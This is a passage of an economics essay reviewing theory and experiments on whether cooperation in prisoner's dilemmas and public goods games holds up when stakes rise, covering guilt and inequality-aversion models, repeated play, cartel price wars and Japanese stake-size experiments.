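# Whether cooperation in social dilemmas holds up at very high stakes

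## Social dilemmas, conditional cooperation and what counts as a high stake

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Fishing fleets that share a stock face one, as do firms that have agreed to keep a price up. Researchers have studied social dilemmas in the laboratory since 1950, and many subjects cooperate, especially when they expect others to do the same. Most of those subjects played for a few dollars. It is much less certain whether people would behave the same way with a year's salary or a company's future at stake, and the answer depends partly on what counts as cooperation and as a high stake.

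### Two games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. If both players cooperate, each receives R, the reward, and if both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

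The amounts below come from an experiment in *Conditional cooperation* (2023). Each cell gives your payoff and then the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **You defect** | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 30 by defecting and 20 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 10 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays 10 more either way, and the other player faces the same payoffs, so two players who care only about their own money both defect and get 10 each instead of 20. In a weak prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector pays the same as cooperating. Television games in which two contestants choose to split or steal a jackpot have this form.

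Larger groups face the same problem in the public goods game, where each member keeps money or puts it in a common pot. Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2006), in *Does Stake Size matter for Cooperation and Punishment?*, write the payoff of member i as

payoff of i = E − cᵢ + γC

where E is the endowment each member starts with, cᵢ is what member i contributes, C is the sum of all contributions and γ is the fixed share of the pot that every member receives, contributors and non-contributors alike. The dilemma requires that γ be less than 1, so that a contributor gets back less than she put in, and that γ times the number of members be more than 1, so that the group as a whole gains.

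*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens each and a γ of 0.4. Each token put in the pot costs its giver a net 0.6 tokens and yields the group 1.6. If all four members give everything, each ends with 32 tokens; if nobody gives, each keeps 20. A member who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 44, and one who gives everything while the other three give nothing ends with 8. These payoffs rank in the same order as those of the prisoner's dilemma, with T = 44, R = 32, P = 20 and S = 8.

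All this assumes that the players meet only once. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row, and John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games with a known last round from games without one. With a known last round, a selfish player defects in it, so she has nothing to protect in the round before and defects there too, and so on back to the start. Without one, a player can threaten to answer the first defection by defecting in every later round, which can make cooperation profitable even for someone wholly selfish, provided that she gives future payoffs enough weight (this weight, a number between 0 and 1, is called the discount factor). Cooperation in repeated play may therefore be self-interest, which is why experimenters who want to know whether people will give up a gain prefer one-shot games. But in *What Do Laboratory Experiments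 Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) suspect that subjects bring habits from everyday life, where people do meet again, and play a one-shot game as if it would be repeated.

### How researchers measured conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation is the willingness to cooperate if others do, or if one expects them to, and to defect otherwise. A single choice does not reveal it, because someone who contributes half her tokens may be generous whatever the others do, or she may expect them to give half and want to match them.

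Fischbacher and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking each subject for a whole schedule of choices. Their 44 subjects, first-year students in Zurich who were not studying economics, each made two decisions. One was a single contribution of 0 to 20 tokens. For the other, they filled in a table with 21 entries, stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three group members. A four-sided die then picked one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three gave their single contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member had entered 5 for that average, she contributed 5 and the pot held 23. A selfish player should enter zero throughout, because no entry can change what the others contribute. The groups played only once, so subjects could not use a rising schedule to build a reputation.

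Half the subjects, 22 of 44, were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Only four matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and just 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above what the others had given. Fischbacher and colleagues describe this pattern as conditional cooperation with a "self-serving bias". Thirteen subjects, about 30%, entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then cut back, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Some of the matching could be habit or confusion, although every subject had answered ten control questions correctly before choosing.

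The sample of 44 students was small, but the result has been replicated. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern and free riding was frequent. They report in the working version (2018) that very few people contribute a substantial amount whatever the others do.

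If some members give nothing and most of the others give slightly less than the average they see, contributions fall from round to round. Fischbacher and colleagues thought stable cooperation among anonymous players very unlikely for that reason. A higher stake might therefore undermine cooperation by turning only a few matchers into free riders, because the remaining matchers would give less in response.

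The contribution table also lets subjects respond to what the others have actually given. Outside the laboratory, people mostly have to choose based on what they expect others to do, as van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) point out in *Split or Steal?*, their study of the British television game *Golden Balls*. A sincere conditional cooperator who expects the other side to defect will defect too, and an observer could not tell her from a free rider.

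### What a larger stake might change

Cooperating before knowing what the other player will do differs from returning cooperation already received. *Conditional cooperation* separates the two by having one player move first and the other respond, with each subject stating a choice for both roles. With the payoffs in the table above, a first mover who cooperates gets 20 if the second mover also cooperates and nothing otherwise. If she defects, she can expect about 10, since few people respond to defection with cooperation. Cooperating first is therefore largely a bet that the second mover will cooperate too, and it breaks even when the chance of that is one half. Once the first mover has cooperated, the second mover faces no uncertainty. She gets 20 if she cooperates and 30 if she defects, so cooperating means giving up a certain 10.

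Larger sums could affect these two decisions differently. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves the break-even chance at one half, yet a cautious person may refuse the larger bet even if she would have taken the smaller one. The second mover faces no risk, but acting on her sense of obligation now costs a thousand times as much. When both players choose at once, an experimenter who sees cooperation fall can't easily tell whether the cause is fear of the sucker's payoff or the temptation to defect. The weak prisoner's dilemma makes this slightly easier, because a player who expects the other to defect loses no money by cooperating.

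Willingness to punish defection may respond to higher stakes differently again. Costly punishment means paying from one's own earnings to reduce those of someone who did not cooperate. In the game that Kocher and colleagues ran, each unit a punisher spent took three from the person punished. A selfish player in a one-shot game would never punish. Yet Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that subjects punished free riders heavily with no material benefit to themselves, and punished more the further the free rider had fallen below the group's standard. Gintis (2005) uses the term strong reciprocity for a disposition both to cooperate and to punish non-cooperators at a personal cost. At higher stakes, one may persist without the other. For example, someone might keep contributing when the sums are large but stop punishing defectors because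 it has become expensive, and defectors who foresee this have less reason to cooperate.

### Four meanings of a high stake

The simplest measure of a stake is the amount of money involved. Subjects in the Zurich experiment earned about $21 on average, which Fischbacher and colleagues considered "a relatively high stake level". The average jackpot in *Golden Balls* was £13,416, or more than $20,000.

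But a sum matters more to someone who earns little, so many researchers measure the absolute stake in hours, days or months of income instead of in currency. Kocher and colleagues ran their public goods game with high-school students in Cape Town, and those in the better-paid version earned an average of 339 rand (about $55 at the time) for about two hours. Casual labourers in South Africa earned between 5 and 25 rand an hour, so they would have needed at least 13 hours of work to make as much. In *Golden Balls*, about half the jackpots exceeded three months of median British earnings, and 21% of the contestants were deciding over more than a year's earnings.

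People also judge a sum by what else was on offer, so a sum that is large by ordinary standards can seem small when much larger ones were possible. Van den Assem and colleagues call this "big peanuts". Before the contestants in *Golden Balls* played for their jackpot, the host stressed the highest amount it could reach, which was £41,150 in the median episode. After that, a jackpot of a few hundred pounds may seem small, though it would be far larger than the payments in nearly any laboratory experiment.

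The fourth meaning, relative temptation, is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, measured against the other payoffs of the same game. It depends on the proportions between the payoffs, not their absolute size. In the table above, the gain is 10, half of what a cooperator gets when both cooperate. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves that proportion unchanged. Raising T alone from 30 to 60 makes the gain twice the reward for mutual cooperation, even though the amounts are still small.

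Confusing these meanings leads to bad inferences. Kocher and colleagues raised the stake by exchanging each token for 7.5 rand instead of 1.5, which multiplied it by five, both in currency and relative to income, but did not change the relative temptation. Jackpots in *Golden Balls* ranged from under £3 to £100,150, and a contestant who stole when the other split always took exactly twice what sharing would have brought. Steady cooperation across such a range would be good evidence about absolute stakes, but very little evidence about a case in which the payoff from defecting had risen and the payoff from cooperating had not.

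### Why many economists expected cooperation to fade

Economists have typically argued that behaviour moves towards rational self-interest as the stakes rise, and van den Assem and colleagues cite three works for this view. The oldest, Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), assumes that people will sacrifice money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, but will do less of both as the sacrifice grows. Rabin illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. He thought most people would turn down 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million. His formal model limits how much fairness can matter to a player but sets no limit on material gain, so a large enough sum always outweighs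 fairness.

The law of demand holds that people buy less of a thing as its price rises. *The Ultimatum Game and the Law of Demand* (Telser, 1995) uses this law to explain results from ultimatum experiments. If people buy fairness with forgone earnings, they should buy less of it when each fair act costs them a month's pay.

Levitt and List make a more careful argument. In their model, a person weighs an action's effect on her wealth against its moral cost, and both grow with the stake. Cheating someone out of a fortune pays better than cheating him out of a dollar, but it also feels worse, and people forgive shoplifting far more readily than the embezzlement of millions. Levitt and List expected wealth to outweigh morality as stakes rise, "although this need not always be the case". I think that qualification is important, because the prediction depends on which of the two grows faster, and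 the model leaves that open.

Rabin himself had doubts. He noted that economists had done little empirical work on the question, and that by many anecdotes people give up substantial amounts to reward kindness or punish unkindness. He also remarked that more people would refuse 10 cents out of $10 million than 10 cents out of a dollar. Refusing costs 10 cents in both cases, but the offer is more insulting when the pot is larger. On this account, fairness should weaken as the cost of acting on it rises, and that cost need not rise with the total at stake. *Fairness in Repeated Games* extends the point to repeated play. When a large total is divided into many rounds with very little at stake in each, cooperation in every round can be an equilibrium among players who care about fairness, even if the number of rounds is finite.

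The question has recently come up about AI developers, who say they would slow down if their rivals did. This is an offer of conditional cooperation. The companies stand to gain or lose far more money than any experimenter could pay, and they would often have to act on a forecast of what their rivals will do.

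## What theory predicts when every payoff is multiplied

A player who cares only about her own money defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whether the stake is $20 or $20 million. If the size of the stake affects anyone's choice, something besides the money in that game must matter too, such as guilt, a dislike of unequal outcomes, the prospect of later rounds or a fear of loss. Economists have models of all of these, but their predictions differ when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor, mostly because the models make different assumptions about whether the other motive grows too.

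### Guilt

In *Friend or Foe?* (2004), Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White try to explain why many contestants on an American game show shared a prize that they could have tried to take. Two players who have won x dollars together each choose friend or foe. If both choose friend, each gets x/2. If only one chooses foe, that player gets all of x, and if both choose foe, neither gets anything. The game is a weak prisoner's dilemma, because a contestant who wants only money never does better by choosing friend. An earlier version, *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003), points out that she does equally well only if she is certain that the other player will choose foe.

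The model adds two feelings, both measured in dollars. G is the guilt of playing foe against a friend, and D is the dismay of playing friend against a foe (the paper writes S for dismay). Your payoffs are then:

| | Other plays friend | Other plays foe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play friend** | x/2 | −D |
| **You play foe** | x − G | 0 |

Suppose you think the other will play foe with probability p. Playing friend is worth (1 − p)x/2 − pD to you, and playing foe is worth (1 − p)(x − G). Friend is better when (1 − p)(G − x/2) > pD. Dividing by 1 − p gives

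G − D × p/(1 − p) > x/2

where p/(1 − p) is the odds that the other plays foe. Half the prize is what you forgo by not taking everything from a friend. Your guilt has to exceed that by enough to cover the dismay you risk. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues call a player with G above x/2 a conditional cooperator. Someone with less guilt plays foe whatever she expects.

If guilt and dismay are fixed sums, cooperation has to disappear as the prize grows. Suppose a player has a guilt of $800 and a dismay of $100. For a prize of $400, she plays friend unless she thinks the chance of meeting a foe is above 86%. As the prize grows, she needs more confidence in her partner, so this limit falls to 75% at $1,000 and 50% at $1,400. From $1,600 upwards, she plays foe even if she is certain her partner will play friend.

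Cooperation can collapse before that point. If half of all players are like her and the other half feel no guilt, she has at least an even chance of meeting a foe, so she stops cooperating once the prize passes $1,400. Two players of her type would still share $1,500 if they could recognise each other. But recognising types can also reduce cooperation. In an example from Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues, half the players are conditional cooperators willing to accept an even chance of meeting a foe. If players could see each other's type, the share choosing foe would rise from 50% to 75%, because conditional cooperators would choose foe against anyone not of their type. What players know about each other can therefore change the cooperation rate a great deal, even if the prize stays the same.

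The prediction is different if guilt and dismay grow in proportion to the prize. If guilt is gx and dismay is dx, x cancels from the condition, leaving g − d × p/(1 − p) > 1/2. A player whose guilt is 80% of the prize and whose dismay is 10% of it shares as long as the chance of meeting a foe is below 75%, whether the prize is $1,000 or $1 million. But if guilt grows more slowly than the prize, it eventually becomes too small to sustain sharing. Suppose guilt is 20√x. For a prize of $100 it is $200, four times the $50 she gives up by sharing. For a prize of $1,600 it is $800, equal to what she gives up, and for larger prizes it is less than what she gives up, even though it keeps growing.

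Contestants on the show cooperated at about the same rate for prizes from $200 to over $16,000, and Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues inferred that guilt and dismay must grow roughly in proportion to the prize. This is reasonable, but it isn't the only possible explanation, since each contestant chose only once. Guilt that didn't grow with the prize would also produce a flat cooperation rate if almost nobody's guilt lay between $100 and $8,000, although it is hard to see why guilt would be distributed like that. The median prize among contestants who played friend was about $2,700, so half of them revealed guilt above $1,350, half the median prize. Only 45% of contestants played friend, so this is about 22% of all contestants, whereas Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues concluded that guilt was that large for nearly half.

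Levitt and List leave open how fast the moral cost of an action grows with the stake. They also make that cost depend on how strong the social norm against the action is and how closely other people are watching. A large prize that attracts an audience could therefore raise the moral cost both through its size and through the closer scrutiny. They also cite a model by Ledyard in which altruism and selfishness trade off so that the stake has no effect on contributions.

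Rabin's model caps the weight of fairness, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only when the stakes are below a fixed limit. His prisoner's dilemma pays each player 4X if both cooperate and X if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6X and the cooperator gets nothing. When both players expect cooperation, his formulas add 3/4 to the utility of a player who cooperates and 1/4 to that of one who defects. Fairness therefore favours cooperating by 1/2 at any scale, while defecting brings 2X more in money. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if 2X is less than 1/2, so X must be below 1/4. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every X. Rabin gives no units for X, so the limit cannot be converted into a sum of money.

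### Dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), assume that some people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are the ones behind. For two players, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is her own money and xⱼ is the other player's. The number α measures how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead, with β no greater than α and at least 0 but less than 1. A player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps her next dollar or gives it to the other.

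If the other player is sure to cooperate, she gets R by cooperating and T − β(T − S) by defecting. She cooperates if

β > (T − R)/(T − S)

With T = 30, R = 20, P = 10 and S = 0, she cooperates with a sure cooperator only if her β is above 1/3. The threshold is the same if the payoffs are 30 million, 20 million, 10 million and zero. Against a sure defector she always defects, since cooperating would leave her both poorer and behind the other player. She is therefore a conditional cooperator. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, she cooperates if she puts the chance of defection below one in six. This cutoff doesn't depend on the scale either, because scaling the payoffs multiplies every term on both sides of the comparison by the same number.

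In the friend-or-foe game, this kind of inequality aversion is the guilt model with G equal to βx and D equal to αx, so guilt and dismay grow in proportion to the prize. Cooperation can still break down for reasons other than the size of the prize. Fehr and Schmidt show that under certain conditions a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, however much the others care about equality.

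Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the same choices at every scale only because it assumes that utility is linear in money and in inequality. Fehr and Schmidt made this assumption for simplicity, and they concede that it "may not be fully realistic". Some results from dictator games, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say, suggested to them that many people's dislike of being ahead is not linear. Steady cooperation across stakes would fit the model well, but the model is not an independent reason to expect cooperation at high stakes, because experiments have to check the assumption behind its prediction.

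### Repeated play when every round grows

The threat to answer a first defection by defecting for ever, which can keep selfish players cooperating, is known as grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

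δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the minimum is 2/4, or 0.5. If every payoff is multiplied by a million, the minimum is 2 million over 4 million, which is still 0.5, because the gain from defecting and the later losses grow by the same factor.

The usual notation omits the size of the stakes. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) follows a common practice in reducing the four payoffs to two numbers, the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector. If the difference between R and P counts as one unit, the gain in this example is 1 and the loss, with S = 0, is 1/2. Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number changes neither. Changing only one payoff does matter, since raising T from 5 to 6 increases the minimum discount factor from 0.5 to 0.6.

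Reaching the minimum makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who each expect the other to defect in every round have no reason to cooperate, however patient they are. The formula also leaves out S, so it doesn't account for how much a player would lose by being the only one to cooperate at the start. It treats δ as given, although the same paper notes that δ can also stand for the probability that the interaction continues. If larger sums make one side more likely to go bankrupt, sell up or leave, δ falls as the stakes rise, and cooperation can fail even though the minimum hasn't changed.

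### One unusually large round

The prediction changes when today's stake grows and later ones do not. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that keep prices high without a contract, each knowing that the others would punish a price cut. In the working version (1984), the firms learn how strong demand is at the start of each period and then choose their prices. If N firms share the monopoly profit equally and one slightly undercuts the rest, it takes the whole market and earns about N times its share, so it gains more in a boom. As punishment, all firms then sell at cost for ever, and the cheat's loss depends on average future demand. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that a boom today gives no information about demand tomorrow, so this loss is the same in a boom as in a slump. If demand is strong enough, the gain from cheating exceeds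 the loss.

The prisoner's dilemma above gives a simple version. Let the discount factor be 0.9. Cooperation is worth R − P = 2 more than mutual defection in each later round, and the weights on those rounds, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, add up to 9. Future cooperation is therefore worth 18. In an ordinary round the temptation is T − R = 2, far below 18. If today's payoffs are k times their normal size, the temptation is 2k, and cooperation survives only while

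2k ≤ 18, or k ≤ 9

At ten times the normal stake, a selfish player defects. With a discount factor of 0.99, the player would keep cooperating up to 99 times the normal stake. With a factor of 0.5, the limit would be the normal stake itself, so any increase would end cooperation.

These limits apply to a large round that will not happen again. Suppose instead that each round, independently of the others, has a one in ten chance of being k times as large. Future cooperation is then worth 16.2 + 1.8k instead of 18, and the players can keep cooperating in the large rounds until k reaches 81. If every later round is as large as today's, there is no limit, and the result is the same as for ordinary repeated play. Cooperation therefore depends less on the size of today's stake than on its size relative to later stakes.

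In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms in a boom can lower their price just far enough that undercutting is no longer profitable, so they still cooperate, but less fully. When the firms can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive one, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stops entirely above some level of demand and can resume once demand falls. That level is lower than the one at which firms with flexible prices must start cutting them, because firms that expect to earn nothing in later booms have less to lose by cheating now. In both versions, full collusion is harder when there are more firms or when they are less patient.

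The result is less general when firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Rotemberg and Saloner give an example in which stronger demand makes cheating no more attractive. They compare the theory with the history of railways, car makers and cement producers. Economists have since tested it on real cartels.

### A prize that ends the game

The limit of nine times the normal stake assumes that there will be later rounds in which to punish defection. Suppose instead that the game continues after today's round with probability h, whatever the players do. Future cooperation is then worth 18h, and selfish players cooperate only up to 9h times the normal stake. If h is 0.5, the limit is 4.5 times the normal stake. If h is 0.1, it falls to 0.9 times, so they defect even in a round of ordinary size.

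Cooperation is harder to sustain if a single defection can decide the game by giving the defector a lead the other player can never make up. With the same payoffs, a player who expects cooperation to continue values the later rounds at 3 × 9 = 27. Normally, a defector expects mutual defection afterward, worth 1 × 9 = 9, so defecting loses her 18 in later rounds. But if a successful defector collects 5 in every later round and nobody can retaliate, those rounds are worth 5 × 9 = 45 to her, and she would defect even if the current round had no payoff.

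A threat of retaliation cannot sustain cooperation in a last round, which is in effect a one-shot game. Guilt or inequality aversion still could, since both can lead people to cooperate in one-shot games. Whether they do depends on whether they grow as fast as the prize. A player whose guilt is equivalent to losing $800, however large the stakes, would defect to win a whole market.

*Fairness in Repeated Games* implies that splitting the prize into instalments would help sustain cooperation. In Rabin's one-shot model, a prisoner's dilemma with X = 100 is far above the limit of 1/4 for cooperation. If the same total is spread over a thousand rounds, X is 0.1 in each round, which is below the limit. Players who care about fairness can then cooperate even in the last round, so cooperation need not unravel from the end. This requires a prize that can be divided, and a decisive lead over a competitor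 may not be.

### Risk aversion

So far we have assumed that a second million dollars is worth as much as the first. For most people it is worth less, and this affects cooperation in two opposite ways. One example is a person who owns $10,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, a standard way to model risk aversion.

If she moves first in the game with payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0, cooperating earns her 20 if the other player reciprocates and nothing otherwise, while defecting earns her about 10. When the payoffs are in dollars, she cooperates if the chance of reciprocation is above about 50%. That threshold rises to 63% when they are in thousands of dollars and 79% when they are in tens of thousands.

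If she moves second, after the other player has cooperated, she can defect for 30 or cooperate for 20. Raising the payoffs from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies her temptation to defect, measured in utility, by about 290 instead of 1,000. Another tenfold increase in the payoffs raises the temptation by only about a third. Her risk aversion keeps the temptation below the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41, however large the payoffs become, so a fixed amount of guilt above that level would keep her cooperating at any stake.

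Only the second effect applies to split-or-steal games, because splitting carries no extra monetary risk, while a larger jackpot makes the second half worth less relative to the first. Cooperation that stays steady for large jackpots on television may therefore hold up less well in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating with a defector costs money.

### Which evidence can test which prediction

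| Evidence | What grows | Prediction it can test |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemmas with different stakes | All payoffs together | Fixed guilt implies less cooperation; proportional guilt and inequality aversion imply no change |
| Prisoner's dilemmas with a higher T | Relative temptation | Less cooperation, on nearly every model; useful mainly as a comparison for pure changes of scale |
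| Public goods games with and without punishment | All payoffs together | Whether contributing and punishing respond to scale in the same way |
| Bargaining, trust and giving for weeks or months of income | The sum relative to income | Whether moral motives grow as fast as the sum, in choices where fear of exploitation plays no part |
| Games whose stakes rise from move to move | The present stake relative to what remains | Whether players stop cooperating when the gain from stopping becomes large |
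| Television games | A jackpot with no later round to protect | The guilt threshold over a very wide range of prizes |
| Cartels and oil quotas | Profits now relative to profits later | Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction that cooperation weakens in unusually profitable periods |
| Conduct of AI developers | A prize that might end the competition | The game-ending prize, though only weakly while nobody knows how many rounds remain |

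## Prisoner's dilemma experiments that change the size of the stake

Multiplying every payoff of a prisoner's dilemma should reduce cooperation if guilt is equivalent to a fixed sum of money, and should change nothing if guilt grows in proportion to the payoffs. Psychologists took up the question early. *Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025) cites a 1968 experiment in which 216 subjects defected more often at larger stakes. An experimenter can test this by running the same game for different amounts of money, but far fewer studies have done so with the prisoner's dilemma than with the ultimatum game. The most informative prisoner's dilemma studies, from Japan, found that a difference of a few dollars can change cooperation a great deal when the same people play for several stakes.

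### When returning cooperation costs more

In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) had subjects in Britain and the United States play a game in which one player chose first and the other responded. Second movers' cooperation depended mostly on what the first mover had done, which Clark and Sefton took as evidence of reciprocation rather than unconditional altruism. Second movers also returned cooperation less often when it cost them more.

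This could mean that conditional cooperation weakens at high stakes, but that depends on which payoffs Clark and Sefton raised, and later papers describe the experiment differently. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with a larger stake, in which first movers cooperated about as often as before but second movers returned cooperation less often. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) attributes the fall to a doubling of T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. This explanation is probably right, since Sefton co-wrote both the original study and the 2022 paper.

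In the game with payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0, doubling every payoff raises a second mover's gain from defecting on a cooperator from 10 to 20, while doubling only T raises it from 10 to 40. When only T doubles, the two players also earn more in total when one exploits the other (60) than when both cooperate (40). Mutual cooperation no longer gave the highest combined earnings in Clark and Sefton's treatment either, so a second mover who wanted the pair to earn as much as possible had no reason to return cooperation. Inequality aversion also predicts that fewer second movers will return it, since the β they need to do so rises from 1/3 to 2/3 in the example. The result is therefore good evidence that people return cooperation less often when defection pays better relative to the other outcomes, but weak evidence about what happens when all the payoffs grow together.

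Second movers were less likely than before to reciprocate cooperation. First movers still did not cooperate significantly less, even though they played ten games, each with a new partner, and learned the outcome of every one. Their willingness to cooperate was a poor guide to how often second movers would reciprocate.

### The same people at three stakes

Yamagishi and colleagues changed all the payoffs in proportion. In their first experiment, 479 non-student residents of a Tokyo suburb and its surroundings, aged 20 to 59, each played nine games with nine different partners. In each game a player received 300, 800 or 1,500 yen (about $2.50, $6.70 or $12.50) and either kept it or gave it to the partner, who then received double. If both give, each ends up with twice the endowment, and if both keep, each ends up with just the endowment. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other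 ends up with three times the endowment. These payoffs are in the same proportions as 30, 20, 10 and 0, so the relative temptation is the same at every stake, and Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that nobody will change her choice.

Everyone played three roles at each stake: choosing at the same time as the partner, choosing first, and choosing second. When choosing second, participants stated what they would do if the first mover had given the money and if the first mover had kept it.

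| Role | Cooperated at 300 yen | Share of those refusing at 1,500 yen who had cooperated at 300 | Lowest possible cooperation rate at 1,500 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at the same time | 84.6% | 74.6% | 39% |
| First mover | 90.8% | 83.6% | 44% |
| Second mover facing a cooperator | 81.8% | 59.9% | 55% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that everyone who cooperated at 1,500 yen had also cooperated at 300. If some had not, the true rate was higher. In all three roles, the effect of the stake was far too large to be due to chance. The exception was second movers whose partner had defected. Most of them defected whatever the stake.

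A second experiment counts against the possibility that 1,500 yen is simply an amount many people don't want to give away. 162 Japanese students each played 30 games with simultaneous choices, for 100, 200 or 400 yen in random order. Polachek and colleagues compared the students' choices at 100 and 400 yen and obtained a z statistic of 22.76. With 1,620 choices at each stake, this corresponds to a gap of about 40 percentage points in cooperation rates between stakes 300 yen apart.

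The students cooperated in 45% of their games overall. Participants aged 20 to 24 in the first experiment had cooperated in 47% of theirs, although they were playing for three to four times as much. If cooperation depended on the absolute amount, the students should have cooperated more. Only 48 people in the first experiment were that young, so the comparison is rough. The students also treated 400 yen as a large stake, while the Tokyo residents were most generous with 300 yen. Cooperation seems to have depended on how a stake compared with the others on offer, as with the "big peanuts" of *Golden Balls*.

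### Why the second movers matter

Someone who stops cooperating at 1,500 yen may be afraid of losing the money. She may also expect her partner to be less willing to cooperate when more is at stake, and if she is a conditional cooperator, she will then defect too. Yamagishi and colleagues consider a related possibility, which they call testing the waters. People may cooperate when the risk is small because they hope to start a profitable relationship, and they may expect others to do the same.

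A second mover whose partner has already cooperated runs no risk of exploitation, because the partner can no longer change what she gets. At 300 yen, she gets 600 if she cooperates and 900 if she defects. At 1,500 yen, she gets 3,000 or 4,500. She will also play her next game with someone else. If she cooperates at 300 yen and defects at 1,500, the reason has to be that cooperating now costs her 1,500 yen instead of 300. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that the effect of stake size does not depend on a risk of exploitation.

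That conclusion is sound, but fear may still have made the effect larger in the other roles. When the stake rose from 300 to 1,500 yen, cooperation fell by at most 27 percentage points among second movers facing a cooperator, compared with at most 45 among simultaneous players and 47 among first movers. The test statistics show the same pattern, at 32 for second movers, 83 for simultaneous players and 77 for first movers. The higher price of cooperating probably explains much of the fall among players who moved without knowing their partner's choice, and fear or pessimism about the partner probably added to it.

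### A good conscience at a low price

Neither simple assumption about guilt fits this evidence. If guilt grew in proportion to the stake, second movers would have made the same choice at 300 and 1,500 yen. A fixed amount of guilt roughly explains their choices, since a person for whom guilt feels as bad as losing 1,000 yen would return cooperation at 300 and 800 yen and defect at 1,500. But fixed guilt should also produce a clear difference between groups whose members each play for only one stake, and most experiments of that kind have found little difference.

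Yamagishi and colleagues propose that some people are "moral bargain hunters", who like to think of themselves as decent and take their own cooperation as evidence that they are. When such a person plays only one game, she can get that evidence only by giving up whatever money cooperation costs in that game. A larger stake makes keeping the money more attractive but also more shameful, and these two effects roughly cancel out. When she plays for several stakes, she can cooperate when the stake is small, feel that she has behaved well, and keep the money when the stake is large.

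To check this, Yamagishi and colleagues had 434 of the Tokyo residents play a single game for 1,000 yen. The 40 who gave everything in that game had cooperated at nearly the same rate at all three stakes in the first experiment (90% at 300 yen, 90% at 800 and 82.5% at 1,500). Of the 151 who gave nothing, 71.5% had cooperated at 300 yen, 49% at 800 and 24.5% at 1,500. Choices at 1,500 yen predicted behaviour in the single game much better than choices at 300 yen did. Yamagishi and colleagues inferred that people treat the highest of several stakes much as they would treat a single one, and that low-stake games raise cooperation above its usual level.

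The account combines two ideas that these experiments can't separate. One is that 300 yen looks small next to 1,500. The other is that people who have already behaved well feel less need to do so again when it would cost them more. To separate the two, an experimenter could show people all three stakes and then let each person play for only one. If comparing the stakes is enough to change behavior, cooperation would still differ between them. If people need a good deed in the low-stakes game to excuse not cooperating in the high-stakes one, those who play only for 1,500 yen should cooperate more than the Tokyo residents did.

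Yamagishi and colleagues also concede that they have no evidence that the people who cooperated only at low stakes were the ones who cared about their image. Seeing several stakes may have made participants aware that the researchers were studying their generosity, and so more anxious to appear decent. Yamagishi and colleagues don't expect the account to hold for every kind of choice. They suggest that few people would pay a little to save a mouse and then refuse to pay a lot to save a man, because having saved the mouse would not relieve their guilt about letting the man die. If they are right, the effect may be limited to dilemmas in which people can lose only money.

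### The order of the stakes and the single game

In the first experiment, all participants faced the stakes in the same order. They made simultaneous choices at 300, 800 and 1,500 yen, then did the same as first movers, and again as second movers. Cooperation might therefore have fallen because people grew tired of giving rather than because the stake rose.

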